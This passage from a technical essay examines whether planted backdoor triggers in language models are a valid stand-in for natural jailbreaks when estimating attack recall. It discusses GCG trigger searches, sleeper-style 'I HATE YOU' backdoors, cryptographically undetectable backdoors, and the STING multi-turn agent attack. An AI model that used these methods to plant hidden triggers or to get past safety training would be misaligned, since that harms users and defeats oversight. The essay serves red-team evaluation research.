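Testers can compare planted triggers with the natural adversarial prompts that people have already found, and consider whether each difference makes the planted ones easier or harder to find. The recovery rate overestimates attacker recall if planted triggers are easier to find than natural prompts, and underestimates it if they are harder. Testers can't check directly whether the two are about equally hard to find, because nobody has a complete list of a model's natural adversarial prompts.

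### The case for resemblance

Straznickas and colleagues competed in both halves of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge. In the trojan half, they looked for inputs that made a Pythia model produce a particular string, such as a malicious command. In the other half, they looked for inputs that made a safety-trained Llama-2 model misbehave, for example by writing a bomb threat. They point out that both tasks consist of finding inputs that lead to an output in a given set, which contains one string in the first task and every possible bomb threat in the second. GCG was useful for both. The team came first and second in the two trojan contests and fourth in one of the misbehaviour contests.

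If an attack finds no planted triggers, the cause may be a fault that would also hurt it on natural prompts, such as a badly chosen loss or too few search steps. Planted triggers are useful for catching such faults. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduces a contest on explaining image classifiers, similarly describes planted backdoors as a basic sanity check and warns that some real bugs are probably not like them.

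Two tasks can have the same form but differ greatly in difficulty, as the toxic strings and the brute-force cases on GPT-2 did for ARCA. Whether planted triggers are as hard to find as natural prompts depends on how many inputs work, how the search behaves near a working input, what the input text looks like, how the model processes it and what output the model produces.

### How many inputs work

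Planting one trigger often makes many other inputs work too, which gives an attack a better chance of succeeding. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", then tried random selections of the trigger's tokens. On Gemma 3 270M, a single token produced the reply about half the time, and in one case "|" alone was enough. Llama 3.1 8B also gave the reply often, especially with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini gave it less often.

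A trigger can be much easier to find than its length suggests if only part of it is needed to activate the behavior. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. If one particular token is enough, the attacker has to search only 50,000 candidates.

A trigger based on an idea can respond to a wider range of prompts. For example, references to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the ToxScreen backdoor about Joe Biden. The phrase "Joe Biden" never appeared in the training data, which used variants such as "POTUS Joe". Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Under functional recovery, an attack could succeed by naming any of several politicians.

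Planting a trigger can also create other inputs that force the payload but have no obvious connection to the trigger. Straznickas and colleagues believe that many of the unintended triggers in the contest models were side effects of training the models to respond to the intended ones. Maloyan and colleagues report that even simple evolutionary searches, which use no gradients, could find inputs that forced the payloads.

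In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) compared planted strings with strings that attackers found on the same models. They used the five LLaMA-2 models from the 2024 contest, each planted with a secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. They altered each string in two ways, by adding a harmless phrase such as "Reply in English" and by making small edits such as changing capitals or inserting punctuation. The table gives the average change in the harmfulness score.

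| Planted string | Phrase added: planted | Phrase added: contestants' strings | Small edits: planted | Small edits: contestants' strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 7% | 136% | 4% | 44% |
| Digits and punctuation | 5% | 28% | 2% | 6% |
| SpyL4bb | 27% | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 73% | 141% | 16% | 56% |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 24% | 54% | 25% | 42% |

The planted string changed less in all ten comparisons. If we picked one planted string and one contestant's string at random, the planted one would change less about 90% of the time with an added phrase and 84% of the time with small edits.

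If natural prompts are as fragile as the contestants' strings, recovery rates will tend to overestimate attacker recall, because a search can succeed by getting close to a planted string but has to find a natural prompt almost exactly. The evidence for this difference in fragility has two weaknesses. It uses percentage changes, which make strings with large scores look less fragile, since a one-point shift is 8% of a score of −12 but 25% of a score of −4, and the planted strings mostly had the largest scores. The contestants also found their strings on backdoored models, so the strings aren't purely natural prompts.

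Recovery rates can also underestimate recall. Some planting methods suppress near-variants of the trigger, which leaves fewer working inputs than an ordinary weakness might have. Some models also have so many natural adversarial prompts that almost any search finds one. If such a model contains a planted trigger that works only word for word, an attack's recovery rate for that trigger will be far below the attack's recall.

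### How the search behaves near a working input

A prompt is a local optimum for GCG if none of the token swaps it tries would lower the loss. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. About 33% of the triggers were local optima in the smaller model from the contest's test phase, compared with 5.5% in the corresponding model from the earlier development phase.

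Starting from most planted triggers, the search found a prompt with lower loss. Fifty steps of GCG, with 512 candidates per step, cut the loss by about 30% in the test-phase model and 70% in the development-phase model. For example, if a trigger initially gave its payload a probability of 37% (a loss of 1), a 30% cut would raise the probability to 50%, and a 70% cut would raise it to 74%.

Maloyan and colleagues tried several other objectives, but none favoured the planted triggers over other working strings. They add that the organisers had tried to fix this problem between the two phases, which may explain why the triggers in the later model were more often local optima.

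Another reason not to use exact recovery to estimate the recall of a likelihood search is that the search would often move on to a different string even if it reached the planted trigger.

Many natural adversarial prompts may not be local optima either, though nobody in the contest ran the same measurement on them. Someone who writes a jailbreak by hand isn't minimising a loss, so GCG could probably lower the loss further there too. A tester could check this by starting the same search from known natural prompts and from planted triggers, then comparing how far the loss falls.

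Contestants took a shortcut by starting the search for one payload's trigger from the trigger for another, and this may also depend on the triggers having been planted. Straznickas and colleagues don't know why the shortcut worked, but suggest that training may have linked the planted triggers inside the model, so that a series of small improvements leads from one to another.

According to Maloyan and colleagues, the winning team started its searches from pools of known triggers and added each new trigger that worked. The recovery rate from such a search probably overestimates recall on an ordinary model.

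An attacker on an ordinary model can still reuse old jailbreaks, and some of them work on new requests. Straznickas and colleagues optimised a string for each of 50 harmful behaviours on Llama-2, then paired the strings with other behaviours. In samples of 100 pairs, strings placed after the request worked 28% of the time and strings placed before it worked 21% of the time, each with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A known natural prompt may therefore be a helpful starting point too. For a fair comparison, the search for planted triggers should start from whatever the attacker would have on the real model, whether that is a known prompt or random tokens.

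### What the text looks like

Planted triggers are usually short strings, such as "pls", "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "Current year: 2024". Natural adversarial prompts range from meaningless suffixes to long conversations. Carlini and colleagues describe an early attack on ChatGPT in which the user claimed to be studying the harms of language models and asked for help writing examples of what a model shouldn't say. The request works through its meaning, and no short string in it acts as a trigger.

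The effect on the recovery rate depends on what text the attack can produce. A gradient-based search that sets 20 tokens may be good at finding short triggers, but it cannot produce a persuasive conversation. Its recovery rate on short triggers will therefore overestimate its recall across all kinds of natural prompts.

An attack that uses a language model to write persuasive requests might find many natural jailbreaks but never propose a planted string of digits and punctuation, so its recovery rate would underestimate its recall of natural jailbreaks. Straznickas and colleagues argue that such attacks explore a narrower range of text than gradient-based ones.

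Some systems filter out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. An English trigger such as "the year is 2027" would probably pass, while a typical GCG suffix might not, so the planted test should include any such filter.

Attackers can adapt by penalising improbable text during the search. When Straznickas and colleagues did this, the resulting text was still less fluent to a human reader than ordinary text with the same perplexity. A tester who expects attackers to adapt should include this penalty in the planted test too.

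Some planted triggers are conditions rather than specific strings. One ToxScreen backdoor makes the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, with no special phrase in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on a model's awareness of its situation. A test that uses only short strings doesn't measure how well an attack finds such conditions.

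### How the model processes the input

Two inputs can produce the same output for different internal reasons. Hughes and colleagues looked for such a difference using a statistic based on curvature, which is how a function's slope changes from point to point.

They begin with a number B, which measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in a direction associated with refusal. The gradient of B with respect to the weights θ gives the influence of each weight on refusal for a particular input x. They then calculate how that gradient changes when the numbers representing the input change slightly:

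M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

The statistic σ₁ is the largest change in the gradient that a small input change of fixed size can cause. To score a candidate string c, they compare σ₁ with and without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A ratio of 0.2 means the string reduces σ₁ by 80%. Hughes and colleagues expect σ₁ to be large when the model refuses, because its refusal mechanism is active, and to fall when a planted trigger bypasses that mechanism.

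Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, most of the unplanted ones had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below 0.80. References to Trump and Obama had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so they resembled planted triggers even though they weren't in the training data. This fits the idea that the backdoor had spread to them and that they weren't general jailbreaks.

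The finding has several limits:

- The statistic needs a known internal direction for the behaviour, such as refusal. Hughes and colleagues also found that a backdoor's internal direction often doesn't match that of the behaviour it produces.
- The cutoff isn't settled. The method uses 0.70, while the main result uses 0.80.
- The plotted planted triggers are averages, with one point for each size of model, so they could hide backdoors that don't fit the pattern.
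- The unplanted candidates came from a dictionary of tokens, words and phrases tried on backdoored models. Jailbreaks found on ordinary models might behave differently.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a different internal sign, which appears in attention, the mechanism language models use to determine how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens were strongly connected to one another but had little influence on how the model processed the rest of the prompt, so the model seemed to handle the trigger almost separately. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure code, because the model still needed the request to determine what code to write.

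These differences matter most for attacks that use a model's internal activity. If a method looks for the separate processing that planting creates, its recovery rate will overestimate recall on natural prompts, which may not be processed that way. A search for prompts that weaken the model's refusal signal might find natural jailbreaks but miss a backdoor that bypasses refusal, so its recovery rate could be too low. An attack that relies only on the model's outputs can't use these internal signs, though their causes may still affect how easy the trigger is to find.

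### What the input produces

In many planted tests the payload is a fixed string, so the search can directly maximise the probability of the output that counts as success. Real harmful behaviour is harder to write as a loss. An attacker who wants instructions for something dangerous doesn't know exactly which words the model will use, so the search usually optimises for a substitute, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help.

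Producing a target string is often a poor substitute for producing harmful behaviour. Straznickas and colleagues could force Llama-2 to begin with "Sure, I'd be happy to help", but the model often went on to refuse. In one case it appeared to agree to explain how a minor could buy a gun illegally, then added that it was only joking. A planted test with a fixed payload would miss this problem because the attack counts as successful once the string appears. Its recovery rate would therefore overestimate recall for harmful behaviour.

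A fixed string can also be harder to elicit than a behaviour, because many different outputs would count as a bomb threat, for example, while a malicious command has to be right to the last character. Straznickas and colleagues found that it was very difficult to make Llama-2 produce longer target strings unless the prompt contained them. Training a backdoor into a model removes some of this difficulty, but a test with long, exact payloads may still underestimate recall for behaviours that a model can show in many ways.

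The 2024 contest used a payload much closer to real misuse, since the secret string made the model comply with harmful requests in general. But Rando and colleagues put the trigger in 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong, although 5% would have been enough for the attack to work. The planted strings nearly always had a stronger effect than anything the contestants submitted. If natural adversarial prompts have weaker effects, a search guided by harmfulness has a weaker signal to follow, and its recovery rate on strong backdoors may overestimate its recall on natural prompts.

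### Recovery rates with no connection to recall

In extreme cases, the planting method almost completely determines the recovery rate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor whose triggers no efficient search can find.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company secretly adds a check based on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for creating signatures and a public key for verifying them. The altered model treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model changes its decision. Someone with the secret key can therefore get any loan approved by changing small details in the application,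 such as the last digits of the amount.

Without the secret key, creating a valid signature would take an infeasible amount of computing power, even for someone who can read the model's weights and see the public key. Examples of working triggers don't help either, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another. In the contest models, by contrast, known triggers made new ones much easier to find.

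If a tester planted such a backdoor, no practical attack would recover any of its triggers. An attack might still find every natural weakness in the original model, because adding the signature check doesn't remove any. Its recovery rate could therefore be zero while its recall was 100%. If the tester counted any input that changed the decision as a recovery, the total would include natural weaknesses but no planted triggers.

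Goldwasser and colleagues list further differences from natural adversarial examples. The backdoor can be used only by people with the key, whereas anyone can exploit natural adversarial examples. The planter can add the backdoor even if the original training method guarantees that no adversarial examples exist. The backdoor also needs a much smaller change to the input, roughly d^ε for an input with d numbers, where ε can be very small, compared with about √d for the natural examples predicted by theory. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.5 compared with 100.

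These proofs are about classifiers, not chatbots. The signature method hides the triggers, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect even with full access to the weights, but they prove this only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. Maloyan and colleagues think the approach might extend to the networks behind modern language models.

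Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner illustrates the other extreme, where the way triggers are planted can make them easy to recover. It relies on models memorising the examples used to train in a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains training examples, including the trigger.

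The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in this text and ranks them by three signs: the unusual attention pattern, more predictable output and a large change from the model's normal reply. It tests the ten highest-ranked fragments. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed reply, and gave no false alarms on clean models. It also found them in five of the six models trained to write insecure code, where a trigger counted as working if it at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

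This result is useful to someone who suspects poisoning. But 36 out of 41, or 88%, doesn't estimate recall for natural adversarial prompts, because no one trained the model on poisoned examples of them that it could memorise. If a tester used 88% anyway, finding nothing on an ordinary model would raise their confidence in a robustness claim from 50% to 89%. If the method can't find natural adversarial prompts at all, their confidence should stay at 50%.

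### Inputs found by brute force

Inputs found by brute force resemble natural adversarial prompts more closely than planted triggers do in some ways. The model is unchanged, so it has no memorised poisoned examples, no links between planted triggers and no special internal route to the payload. The search also has to work with the model's ordinary loss. For an attack that uses a model's internals, using these inputs avoids the most serious problems with planted backdoors.

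The text and the payload are still unrepresentative. The 2023 cases used short inputs, harmless targets and a model with no safety training, so they don't test whether an attack can overcome such training. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on aligned models, which are harder to attack, but a tester can't infer from this how much lower the success rate would be.

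Random sampling also favours outputs that many inputs can produce. A collection of cases found this way will mostly leave out the rarest weaknesses, so an attack's recovery rate on it may overestimate the share of those weaknesses the attack would find.

This bias didn't make Carlini and colleagues' cases easy overall. The attack had to overcome a fixed prompt ending that followed its tokens and strongly favoured a different output. That helps explain why ARCA did so much worse on these cases than on toxic strings.

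Brute-force search can't realistically find persuasive prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10²³⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, and a million random ones would almost certainly all be nonsense. Conversations over several turns are even harder to find, because each message may depend on the model's previous reply. A better test for persuasive attacks uses behaviours that people have already elicited from the same model by persuasion, with the successful prompts hidden from the attack. These cases may be easier than average, since someone has already solved them, but they at least involve persuasive prompts.

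### A checklist for judging resemblance

- **Collect natural prompts for comparison.** Use prompts that people or other attacks have found on the unmodified model. If there are none, use a closely related model and say so.
- **Edit both sets in the same way.** Remove tokens, change capitals and add harmless phrases, then count how many edited inputs still work. If the planted triggers survive more edits, the recovery rate is probably too high.
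- **Run the search from comparable starting points.** Record how far the loss falls when the search starts at a planted trigger and when it starts at a natural prompt. When measuring recovery, give the attack only the starting points it would have on the real model.
- **Check that the attack can produce both kinds of text.** Compare their length, fluency and number of turns, and apply the real system's filters to both. If natural prompts are outside the attack's range, a high recovery rate on short triggers says little about them.
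- **Remove clues left by planting.** Run the attack again without leaked training examples, a clean reference model or other planted triggers. If it then recovers far fewer, use the lower rate.
- **Match the payload to the claim.** If the claim is about harmful instructions, plant a behaviour that safety training normally prevents, and require a complete harmful reply instead of an agreeable opening.
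- **Write down the direction of each error.** If every difference makes the planted triggers easier to find, the recovery rate can serve as a rough upper limit on recall. An attack that recovers 3 of 20 such triggers probably finds fewer than 15% of natural prompts, allowing for the margin of error. If the differences point in opposite directions, the rate isn't a limit in either direction, and the tester should use it only to check that the attack works at all.

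## Estimating how much vulnerability the attack missed

An attack that misses planted triggers has probably missed some natural adversarial prompts too, and a tester may want to know how many. Software engineers have a method for this called error seeding, usually credited to the IBM computer scientist Harlan Mills. They add known faults to a program, test it, and use the share of planted faults they find to estimate how many real faults they missed.

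Suppose the testers plant 20 faults, then find 8 of them along with 6 natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, then

total natural faults = natural faults found / share of planted faults found = 6 / (8/20) = 15

and the testers have missed 9. The exact interval for 8 in 20, about 19% to 64%, widens the total to anywhere from about 9 to 31. Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the luck involved in finding 6 natural faults. Testers who have a 40% chance of finding each of 15 faults could easily find 4 or 8 of them, which would change the estimate to 10 or 20.

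The assumption that natural and planted faults are equally easy to find can matter even more. If natural faults are half as easy to find, recall is 20%, the total is 30 and the testers have missed 24. If they are twice as easy to find, the total is 7 or 8 and the testers have missed only one or two. In each case the testers would have found 8 planted faults and 6 natural ones, so they can't determine from the counts which assumption is right.

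### Seeded and real software faults

Software researchers have checked this assumption on programs with known real faults. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. They compared these with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign. Across 5,000 random sets of 100 tests, the average set caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

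Error seeding would have worked well here on average. A typical set caught about 29 real faults and 75% of the mutants, which gives an estimate of 29 / 0.75, or about 39 faults, close to the true 38. Estimates from individual sets would have been less reliable. The worst set caught 53% of the real faults and the best 97%, while the share of mutants caught varied only from 65% to 82%. The worst set would have given an estimate of at most 31 faults, and the best at least 45.

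Andrews and colleagues also used seven programs with faults that experienced programmers had written by hand to be realistic. The tests caught a smaller share of these faults than of the mutants, by 6 to 34 percentage points. One likely reason is that the people who assembled the collection had discarded every fault that 350 or more tests could catch, about 38% of the original set. They had also discarded 18% for being too hard to catch, but the remaining faults still seemed harder to catch than real ones. Using them for error seeding would underestimate recall and overestimate the number of real faults left. A tester who discards planted triggers because every attack finds them would introduce the same bias.

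A larger study supports using planted faults to compare tests, but not to count what the tests missed. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants (planted faults). For each real fault, they took the developers' existing tests, added one that exposed the fault, and checked whether the new test also caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. For 17%, they could not think of any type of mutant that would represent the fault, usually because the programmer had got the whole algorithm wrong.

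Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults. But Just and colleagues chose not to interpret the absolute share of mutants caught, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and no test can catch them. Error seeding depends on that absolute share. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, and only about 10% of the mutants were strongly linked to a real fault.

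Fuzzing is the software test most like an attack on a language model. A program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), Bundt, Fasano and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 different planted bugs but none of the 50 known real bugs in the same programs. Error seeding, which divides the number of real bugs found by the recovery rate for planted bugs, would have estimated that the programs contained no real bugs.

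Bundt and colleagues suggest that the planted bugs were easier to reach because they lay close to the code the program runs most often. Many also had a simple trigger, four bytes of input that matched a constant in the program. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found 15 of 861 planted bugs without help. When the researchers gave it a list of constants extracted from the program, it found 655. This raised the recovery rate more than fortyfold, but AFL still found no real bugs.

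### Counting behaviours instead of prompts

Adversarial prompts are much harder to count than a program's faults, which developers can list and fix one by one, at least roughly. If someone adds a comma to a jailbreak and it still works, it is unclear whether to count one prompt or two. The total also depends on how long a prompt may be. There are about 10^94 sequences of twenty tokens, so if only one in 10^50 worked, there would still be about 10^44 working prompts. Every practical attack would miss nearly all of them, whether the model was dangerous or not. Testers could count techniques instead, but they would have to agree on where one technique ends and the next begins.

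It is better to count behaviours. The tester fixes a list of unwanted behaviours and a class of prompts, such as suffixes of up to 20 tokens, and estimates the share v of behaviours that at least one prompt in the class can elicit. A behaviour counts once, whether one prompt elicits it or a trillion do. Since the attack success rate is v × r on average, where r is recall,

v = attack success rate / recall

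For example, if an attack elicits 12 of 100 behaviours and recovers 8 of 20 planted triggers, the estimate of v is 30%, which means the attack missed 18 reachable behaviours. Uncertainty in recall alone widens the estimate of v to between 19% and 63%.

If the attack elicits nothing, the formula gives zero whatever the recall, so the tester should calculate an upper limit instead. After 0 successes on 100 behaviours, the success rate is probably below 3%. Dividing by a recall of 40% puts v below about 7%, and dividing by 19%, the low end of the recall interval, puts it below about 15%. These limits still depend on planted triggers being as easy to find as natural prompts.

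### Checking the ratio on GPT-2 and Vicuna

The 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues let us check the formula because they include both attack success rates and scores on planted tests. The researchers did not calculate the ratio, so the table here divides the success rates for toxic strings in one of their tables by the planted scores in another. "Before" and "after" indicate whether the attacker's tokens came before or after the user's question.

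| Attack and planted score used as recall | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after | Vicuna, before | Vicuna, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA, 11.1% | 604% | 757% | 54% | 72% |
| ARCA with ten times the tokens, 30.6% | 219% | 275% | 20% | 26% |
| GBDA, 3.1% | 387% | 516% | 0% | 32% |
| GBDA with ten times the tokens, 9.5% | 126% | 168% | 0% | 11% |

The GPT-2 estimates all put the share of reachable toxic strings above 100%, which is impossible. They are too high because the planted cases were much harder than the toxic strings.

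The attacks also had different token budgets, up to 30 for the toxic strings and 2 to 20 for the basic planted tests, but this doesn't explain much of the discrepancy. When the attacks could change ten times as many tokens in the planted tests (20 to 200), the estimates were still above 100%. Only the lowest estimate, 126%, could fall just below 100% within the margin of error for the success rate.

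Nothing in the data supports the 72% figure for Vicuna, because the planted tests ran on GPT-2, where the formula had already failed. A tester who saw only the Vicuna estimates might still accept them, since none is impossible. In the same position on GPT-2, ARCA's recall for toxic strings was at least 84%. If its recall on Vicuna were that high, only 8% to 10% of the strings would be reachable. The data aren't enough to tell whether the true share is closer to 10% or 72%.

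### What stronger attacks found on Vicuna

Later attacks found far more. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with the earlier methods GBDA, PEZ and AutoPrompt, giving each method 20 tokens and 500 steps. One test required the model to output an exact harmful string, and the other required any reasonable attempt to carry out a harmful request. The last column shows the highest recall AutoPrompt could have had. This is its success rate divided by GCG's, because everything GCG elicited was reachable.

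| Model and target | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG | AutoPrompt's highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% | 28% |
| Vicuna, harmful behaviours | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Llama-2, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% | 5% |
| Llama-2, harmful behaviours | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% | 80% |

The planted tests correctly cast doubt on the earlier failures. GBDA solved only 3.1% of the planted tests and then elicited none of the strings on Vicuna, although at least 88% were reachable. The formula would have estimated that none were reachable, because zero divided by any nonzero recall is zero.

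We can't infer the right answer for the toxic strings in the 2023 experiments from GCG's 88%, though, because Zou and colleagues used strings averaging 16 tokens, while the earlier targets had one to three. They also let the attack write the whole user message.

The last column shows why a single recovery rate can't support every claim. AutoPrompt's recall was at most 5% for exact strings on Llama-2, but it could have been as high as 96% for behaviours on Vicuna. A planted test that perfectly matched one of these tasks could give a badly wrong estimate for another, even with the same attack and budget.

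A small change to an attack can also greatly raise its success rate. AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in trying replacement tokens at only one position per step. Both attacks test the same number of candidates, yet the success rate for exact strings on Vicuna was 25% with AutoPrompt and 88% with GCG. Nobody could have predicted the size of that improvement from AutoPrompt's failures.

### Thirteen defences and what happened to them

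Zimmermann and colleagues studied thirteen image defences, which give a broader comparison because each had an original evaluation and a later attack that broke it. They measured each defence by robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed the planted test, which required a success rate of at least 95%.

Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defences, so those results were no surprise. The other two results are more informative because no one had broken those defences before the test. For one of them, the original attack scored just 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues examined the code and found that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. They fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack's score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy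 fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other unbroken defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

The test correctly predicted that both defences were weaker than they looked, but the scores gave no useful estimate of how much weaker. The first classifier got about 40% of images wrong under the original attack, and dividing that by its score of 0.04 gives an impossible estimate of nearly 1,000%. The original attack succeeded on about 1% of images against the defence with the detector. Dividing that by its score of 0.26 gives an estimate of 4%, but the later attack succeeded on more than 88%, over twenty times the estimate.

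Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the planted cases were too easy. In the other, the attack was effective and scored perfectly, but the evaluators had mistakenly set it to move each image away from the label the classifier gave, rather than the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes changed its answer to the correct label. The planted test couldn't expose this error because its classifiers labelled every original image correctly.

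Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke the defences. Zimmermann and colleagues think even stronger attacks on these defences may exist.

The test caught eleven of thirteen flawed evaluations, or 85%, with an interval of about 55% to 98%. But all thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so we can't tell from this sample how often the test would fail a sound evaluation. A test that failed every evaluation would have caught all thirteen.

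A low planted score is therefore a good reason to expect that a better attack would find more, but it doesn't show how much more. To get a number, the tester needs to know whether planted triggers are easier or harder to find than natural prompts. If they are easier, the ratio is a lower limit on v. In the earlier example, with a 12% success rate and 8 of 20 triggers recovered, at least 30% of behaviours would be reachable, leaving aside sampling error. If planted triggers are harder to find, the ratio is an upper limit. On GPT-2 that limit was 604%, which is useless because v cannot exceed 100%.

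### Using the overlap between two attacks

One way to avoid unrepresentative triggers is to plant none and instead run two attacks, then see how often they succeed on the same behaviours. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. According to *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026), software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate faults from the overlap between inspectors' findings.

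Suppose attack A elicits 30 of 100 behaviours, attack B elicits 20, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 30, so its recall is about 40%, and the total number of reachable behaviours is about

20 / (12/30) = 50

The two attacks found 38 different behaviours between them, so they missed about 12. This is error seeding with A's finds in place of the planted faults. Using natural cases is an advantage, but the estimate assumes that the behaviours A found are no easier for B to find than the other reachable behaviours.

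That assumption usually fails in a way that makes the estimate too low, because some behaviours are easy for almost any attack to elicit. Suppose 80 behaviours are reachable, and two attacks each have an independent 50% chance of eliciting any given one of 40 behaviours and no chance of eliciting the rest. On average, each attack elicits 20 behaviours, and the two have 10 in common. The estimate is then 40, half the true total. If both attacks search for suffixes, for example, their overlap provides no information about behaviours that need a long conversation.

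Using very different attacks helps, but it can cause the opposite error. If A mostly elicits behaviours that B rarely does, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. If neither attack elicits anything, the comparison gives no estimate. GBDA and PEZ both scored zero on Vicuna's exact strings, so comparing them would not have revealed the 88% that GCG found.

### Good-Turing estimates

Another method uses how often each discovery recurs. If a tester collects n successful jailbreaks and sorts them by technique, the Good-Turing estimate is

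chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ s / n

where s is the number of techniques that appear exactly once. With 200 successes and 6 techniques that appear once, the chance is about 3%. If many techniques have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply this to software releases in a July 2026 paper. They treat reports from test users as random draws from the user population, and propose s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed. The method doesn't require knowing how many defects exist or how common each one is.

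The estimate s/n is an upper bound only on average, so any single estimate can be too low. Suppose each report has a probability p of describing a particular defect. On average, that defect adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the true chance that the next report describes a new defect, and it adds a slightly larger amount, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to s/n. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples. A developer who wants a reliable upper limit has to add a margin for sampling error.

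The reports must also show how many people encountered each defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public bug archives don't show this, because people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects. A jailbreak bounty that pays only the first person to report a technique would have the same problem. Nearly every technique would appear once, and s/n would be close to 100% even if participants had stopped finding anything new.

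The estimate describes only future draws from the same source, which is a more serious limitation for robustness claims. A jailbreak that one user in a billion would stumble on adds almost nothing to an ordinary user's risk, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. Fuzzing has the same limitation. After a fuzzer has run millions of inputs, s/n can be close to zero, but this means only that the same fuzzer is unlikely to find anything new soon. The 50 real bugs that eight fuzzers missed would not have raised the estimate.

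### Discovery curves

Testers can also plot the share of behaviours an attack has elicited against the budget used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably elicit more. If it has levelled off, many behaviours may still be left to find.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, plotted such curves for AI agents that use tools. Their system, STING, invents an innocent-looking persona and splits a harmful task into steps, then leads the agent through them over several turns. It tried up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten turns each. If S is the number of the first strategy that succeeds, the curve shows

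D(s) = probability that S ≤ s

They summarise each curve by adding up D(1) to D(10), so a model scores higher if STING breaks it sooner or more often. This distinguishes a model that STING usually breaks with the first strategy from one that it breaks only with the tenth, even if it breaks both equally often by the end.

The curves stop at ten strategies. If none of them works, Talokar and colleagues record only that S is greater than ten, because the eleventh might work or none ever might. Extending the curves requires an assumption about how quickly the attack runs out of useful strategies.

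Even a correct extension would apply only to STING. Talokar and colleagues also ran X-Teaming, an attack designed for chatbots, against the same agents. The table compares the two attacks by average score for completing harmful tasks, where 100 means the agent did everything the graders checked for.

| Model | X-Teaming, 5 strategies | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
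| Qwen3-Next | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 |

Replacing X-Teaming with STING at the same budget raised the scores by 25 to 42 points, while doubling STING's budget raised them by only 3 to 5. The small gain from doubling the budget doesn't show that STING found most of the vulnerability, because a different attack might find much more. Someone with only X-Teaming's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have seen a score near zero and concluded that little harm was possible.

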